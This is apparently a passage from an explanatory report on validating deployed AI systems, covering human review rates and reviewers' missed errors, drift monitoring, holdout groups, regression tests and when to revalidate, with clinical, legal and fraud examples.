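Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. For the models to qualify at a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better than GPT-5.4's did.

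The researchers chose the cut-offs on half the cases and tested them on the other half, where the lower confidence limit had to reach 76%. Nobody reviewed the answers. Instead, the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which caps the reliability of the whole arrangement at 90%. Even at a target of 85%, people would have had to review more than 90% of each agent's answers. The researchers also calculated what share of reviewed cases had to end up right for each agent to meet the 76% target. It was 68% for Sonnet 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.4.

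### Can human review make up for weak validation?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation. But people who check an AI system's work miss many of its errors.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary-care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. According to epocrates, the physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

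Experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures may not apply to a real clinic.

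In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI.

Such catch rates undo much of the benefit of a low review burden. Ahuja's study had no human reviewers, so its calculation in effect assumes that people correct every error in the answers they check. Suppose a governed system produces 1,000 answers, of which 52 are wrong, and the cut-off leaves ten of those errors among the answers nobody checks. If reviewers catch the other 42, the final error rate is 1%. If they catch 80% of them, it is 1.8%, and if they catch a third, it is 3.8%.

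The same problem could disqualify Sonnet 5. It was right on about 46% of the cases it sent for review, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. If reviewers corrected a third of its errors and introduced none, accuracy on those cases would rise to about 64%, just short of the 68% it needs.

Some evidence also supports review. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors are probably easier to catch because a reviewer can compare the note with what the doctor said. Omissions are harder to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong. At the law firm, a lawyer who looks up the filing deadline is therefore a much better safeguard than one who reads the memo and finds the date plausible.

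Checking properly takes time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. If a full check always finds any error, checking every brief saves time overall when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of them contain an error. If reviewers find only a third of errors, the break-even rate is 13.5%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves.

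Human reviewers don't need to check every answer if the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They can spend their time on the doubtful answers and check each one thoroughly. On Ahuja's summaries of real filings, though, the AUC for stated confidence averaged 0.52, barely better than chance, and summaries are slow to check. Triage also doesn't catch errors the system makes with confidence. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a Wilson lower limit to certify which clinical outputs a hospital may accept automatically, but its accounting leaves out the clinicians' time.

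Human review can therefore make a moderately accurate system safe to use, but it cannot replace validation. To work out how many errors will get through, an organisation needs to know how often the system errs and what share of those errors reviewers catch. It can measure that share by planting known errors in the review queue and removing them before anything goes out. The EU's AI Act has a weaker requirement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Article 14, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. The physicians in Biro's experiment might have been aware of that tendency and still missed the errors.

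### Outcomes that arrive late or stay hidden

After release, real outcomes should show whether the system is right, but they often arrive late or not at all. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams in four of the seven sessions had trouble collecting outcomes systematically. Some waited too long for feedback, and one had no way to ask customers for it.

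In three sessions, the system's own actions hid the outcome. If a fraud filter blocks a payment, for example, the cardholder never gets the chance to report it as fraud. Teams in two sessions therefore kept a holdout group, a small random share of cases for which the system makes a prediction but nobody acts on it. If the company with the fraud filter let through a random 1% of its 19,316 flagged payments, it would allow about 89 frauds and learn the filter's precision to within about seven percentage points. Two other teams could not use holdouts because of regulation or the risk to the business. A hospital, for instance, could not reasonably leave urgent scans in the ordinary queue to see what happened.

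Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, compared patients whose clinicians had help from an AI tool with patients whose clinicians did not, without withholding ordinary care. The tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and shows a red warning for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda also ran the tool in the background for clinicians who could not see its output, so it could compare how often each group ended a visit with a red warning unresolved.

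In the first month, the clinicians who saw the warnings did only slightly better. Penda found that some of them were writing up visits afterwards, so a patient might collect medicine before the tool had checked the prescription. Penda kept the tool but coached clinicians to record each visit as it happened and to run the tool before the next step. An accuracy test before release would not have exposed this problem, because it came from the clinics' routine. However, counting unresolved red warnings cannot show whether the tool's advice is right, because the tool itself classifies warnings as red. A lower count shows only that clinicians are following the advice.

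A system can also appear less accurate because it works. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies high-risk patients. If staff act on its warnings and prevent the harm, its predictions look wrong.

This complicates the evidence from Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, who followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed validation, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One of them predicts which patients will need intensive care within a day:

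| Period | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| First six months of use | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| After six months | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. When the slope is below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. The AUC hardly changed in the first six months because the system still ranked patients well, but the predicted risks themselves had already become less reliable. This matters because the ward team reviews patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

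The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients, which suggests that hospital routines had changed. But ward teams were acting on the predictions, so successful treatment may account for some of the decline. The study has a single author and does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot easily check its findings. It shows why a hospital should monitor missing inputs, which are visible immediately, while confirmed diagnoses for one of the systems took two to eight weeks.

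### Spot checks and audits of unflagged cases

The invented hospital is lucky that its radiologists eventually read every scan, so they find the urgent ones the system left in the ordinary queue. With about 70 urgent scans a week, a system with 97.5% recall misses about two of them on average. If the hospital investigates whenever the system misses six or more in a week, it will have a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. If recall falls to 90%, it will investigate in about 71% of weeks. The radiologists still need to read some scans without seeing the system's flags.

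Most filters offer no such help, since nobody looks at what they let through. The usual remedy is to have experts check a random sample, including cases the system did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates why those cases matter with a simulation of US food-aid payments in which the AI could not detect some kinds of error. Even when it caught every error it could detect, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27.

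Random checks have little chance of finding very rare errors. The fraud filter missed 82 frauds among the more than 109 million payments it passed. An analyst who checked 10,000 of those payments at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one of the frauds. Cardholders' reports and extra checks on payments that the filter nearly flagged are more useful for finding such rare errors.

A model judge that checks outputs also needs to be checked. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge re-mark a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled, to see whether its behaviour has changed. Clinicians should also review fresh cases, including some outputs that the judge rejected, because otherwise nobody will notice if it blocks good answers.

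### What drift alarms cannot show

A drift alarm compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones and warns when their distribution has changed. It needs no reference answers, so it can run constantly. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that detecting a change in the data and detecting a loss of performance are separate statistical tests. For example, a seasonal sale can change what people buy without making a fraud filter any worse.

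The alarm can also stay silent when the system's answers become wrong. For example, if the shipping rules change, customers may keep asking the same questions, so the inputs look the same.

Practitioners in Leest's focus groups could easily see that a number had changed but found it hard to tell whether the change mattered. Teams in two sessions complained of many false alarms. One team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. This makes alarms more credible but may miss faults that affect only one signal.

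Teams usually turned to people who know the field for an explanation. Participants in two sessions described domain assertions, such as a rule that about 5% of cases should be positive. But in five of the seven sessions, at least some checks by experts remained informal. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose team hears from colleagues when they notice a strange output. Colleagues can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they notice only what they happen to see, and their knowledge is lost when they leave. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not examine dashboards or incident records, so they may have missed some practices.

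### Turning errors into tests

An expert should first confirm any reported error, because the person reporting it may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that extract quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half the disagreements between the AI and human staff were human errors.

Once an expert confirms an error, the team can save the input, the correct answer and the reason for it as a regression test, and run it on every later version. For example, if a law firm's system applies the wrong appeal period to a tax case, the firm adds that case and a few variants with other dates and courts. The variants help show whether the developers have fixed the cause of the error or only that one answer.

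Regression tests cannot be used to estimate accuracy, because they consist of cases the system once got wrong. Passing all of them shows only that known faults have not returned. Like other stored examples, each test needs a date and an owner.

Some errors call for a change to the requirement as well. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends using what monitoring finds to update the requirements for the next version. It assigns developers to track drift and stability, and the organisations that use the system to monitor its safety in their own work. The two groups need a way to report to each other, or a hospital may see an error repeatedly without the developer learning of it.

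### When to validate again

A validation result holds for a particular system, requirement and setting. The formula D, S ⊢ R from requirements engineering is a convenient way to work out what a change affects.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | S, the system's behaviour | Run the regression tests, then test on a fresh sample and reset the confidence cut-off |
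| Changed rule or guideline | R, what counts as correct | Have experts update the criteria and reference answers, then mark the outputs again |
| New users | D, how people use the system | Look at what they ask and measure how many errors they catch |
| New site | D, the inputs and local routines | Test on local cases, first in silence |

How much of a test the team must repeat depends on what changed. Under the method of Chatrath and colleagues, a new reliability target or a new estimate of reviewers' skill requires only a recalculation. If the marking criteria change, the team can mark stored outputs again, provided it kept everything the new criteria require. If the model, its tools or the kind of case changes, the team has to run the system again.

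Customers can easily miss a new model version when a supplier hosts and updates the model. The contract should therefore require notice of updates and, if possible, let the customer keep the old version until it has tested the new one. For cancer genomics, *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) also recommends periodic revalidation, because guidelines and genetic databases change even when the model does not.

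New users matter most when the safeguard is human review. When the AI was wrong in the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. A hospital that moves the checking from senior to junior staff therefore weakens the safeguard, even if the software stays the same.

A test at one site is poor evidence of how an AI system will perform at another. The Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when one large academic centre checked it on its own patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis there and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. In *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, Mikkelsen (2026) studied a correction to the way an AI system searches clinical text. The correction can help in one setting and do harm in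 another, and the published literature was not a reliable guide to which, so a hospital may have to measure the effect locally.

Many hospitals don't do these checks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

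Revalidation also needs a rule for what to do with the system in the meantime. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when the inputs it needs are unavailable or its performance falls outside limits set in advance, and preparing a procedure for returning to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the fault, but if a rule or the patients have changed, the earlier version will be wrong too, and staff need to be able to work without the system. At the hospital, the nurses therefore have to stay in practice at marking urgent scans from the referral form.
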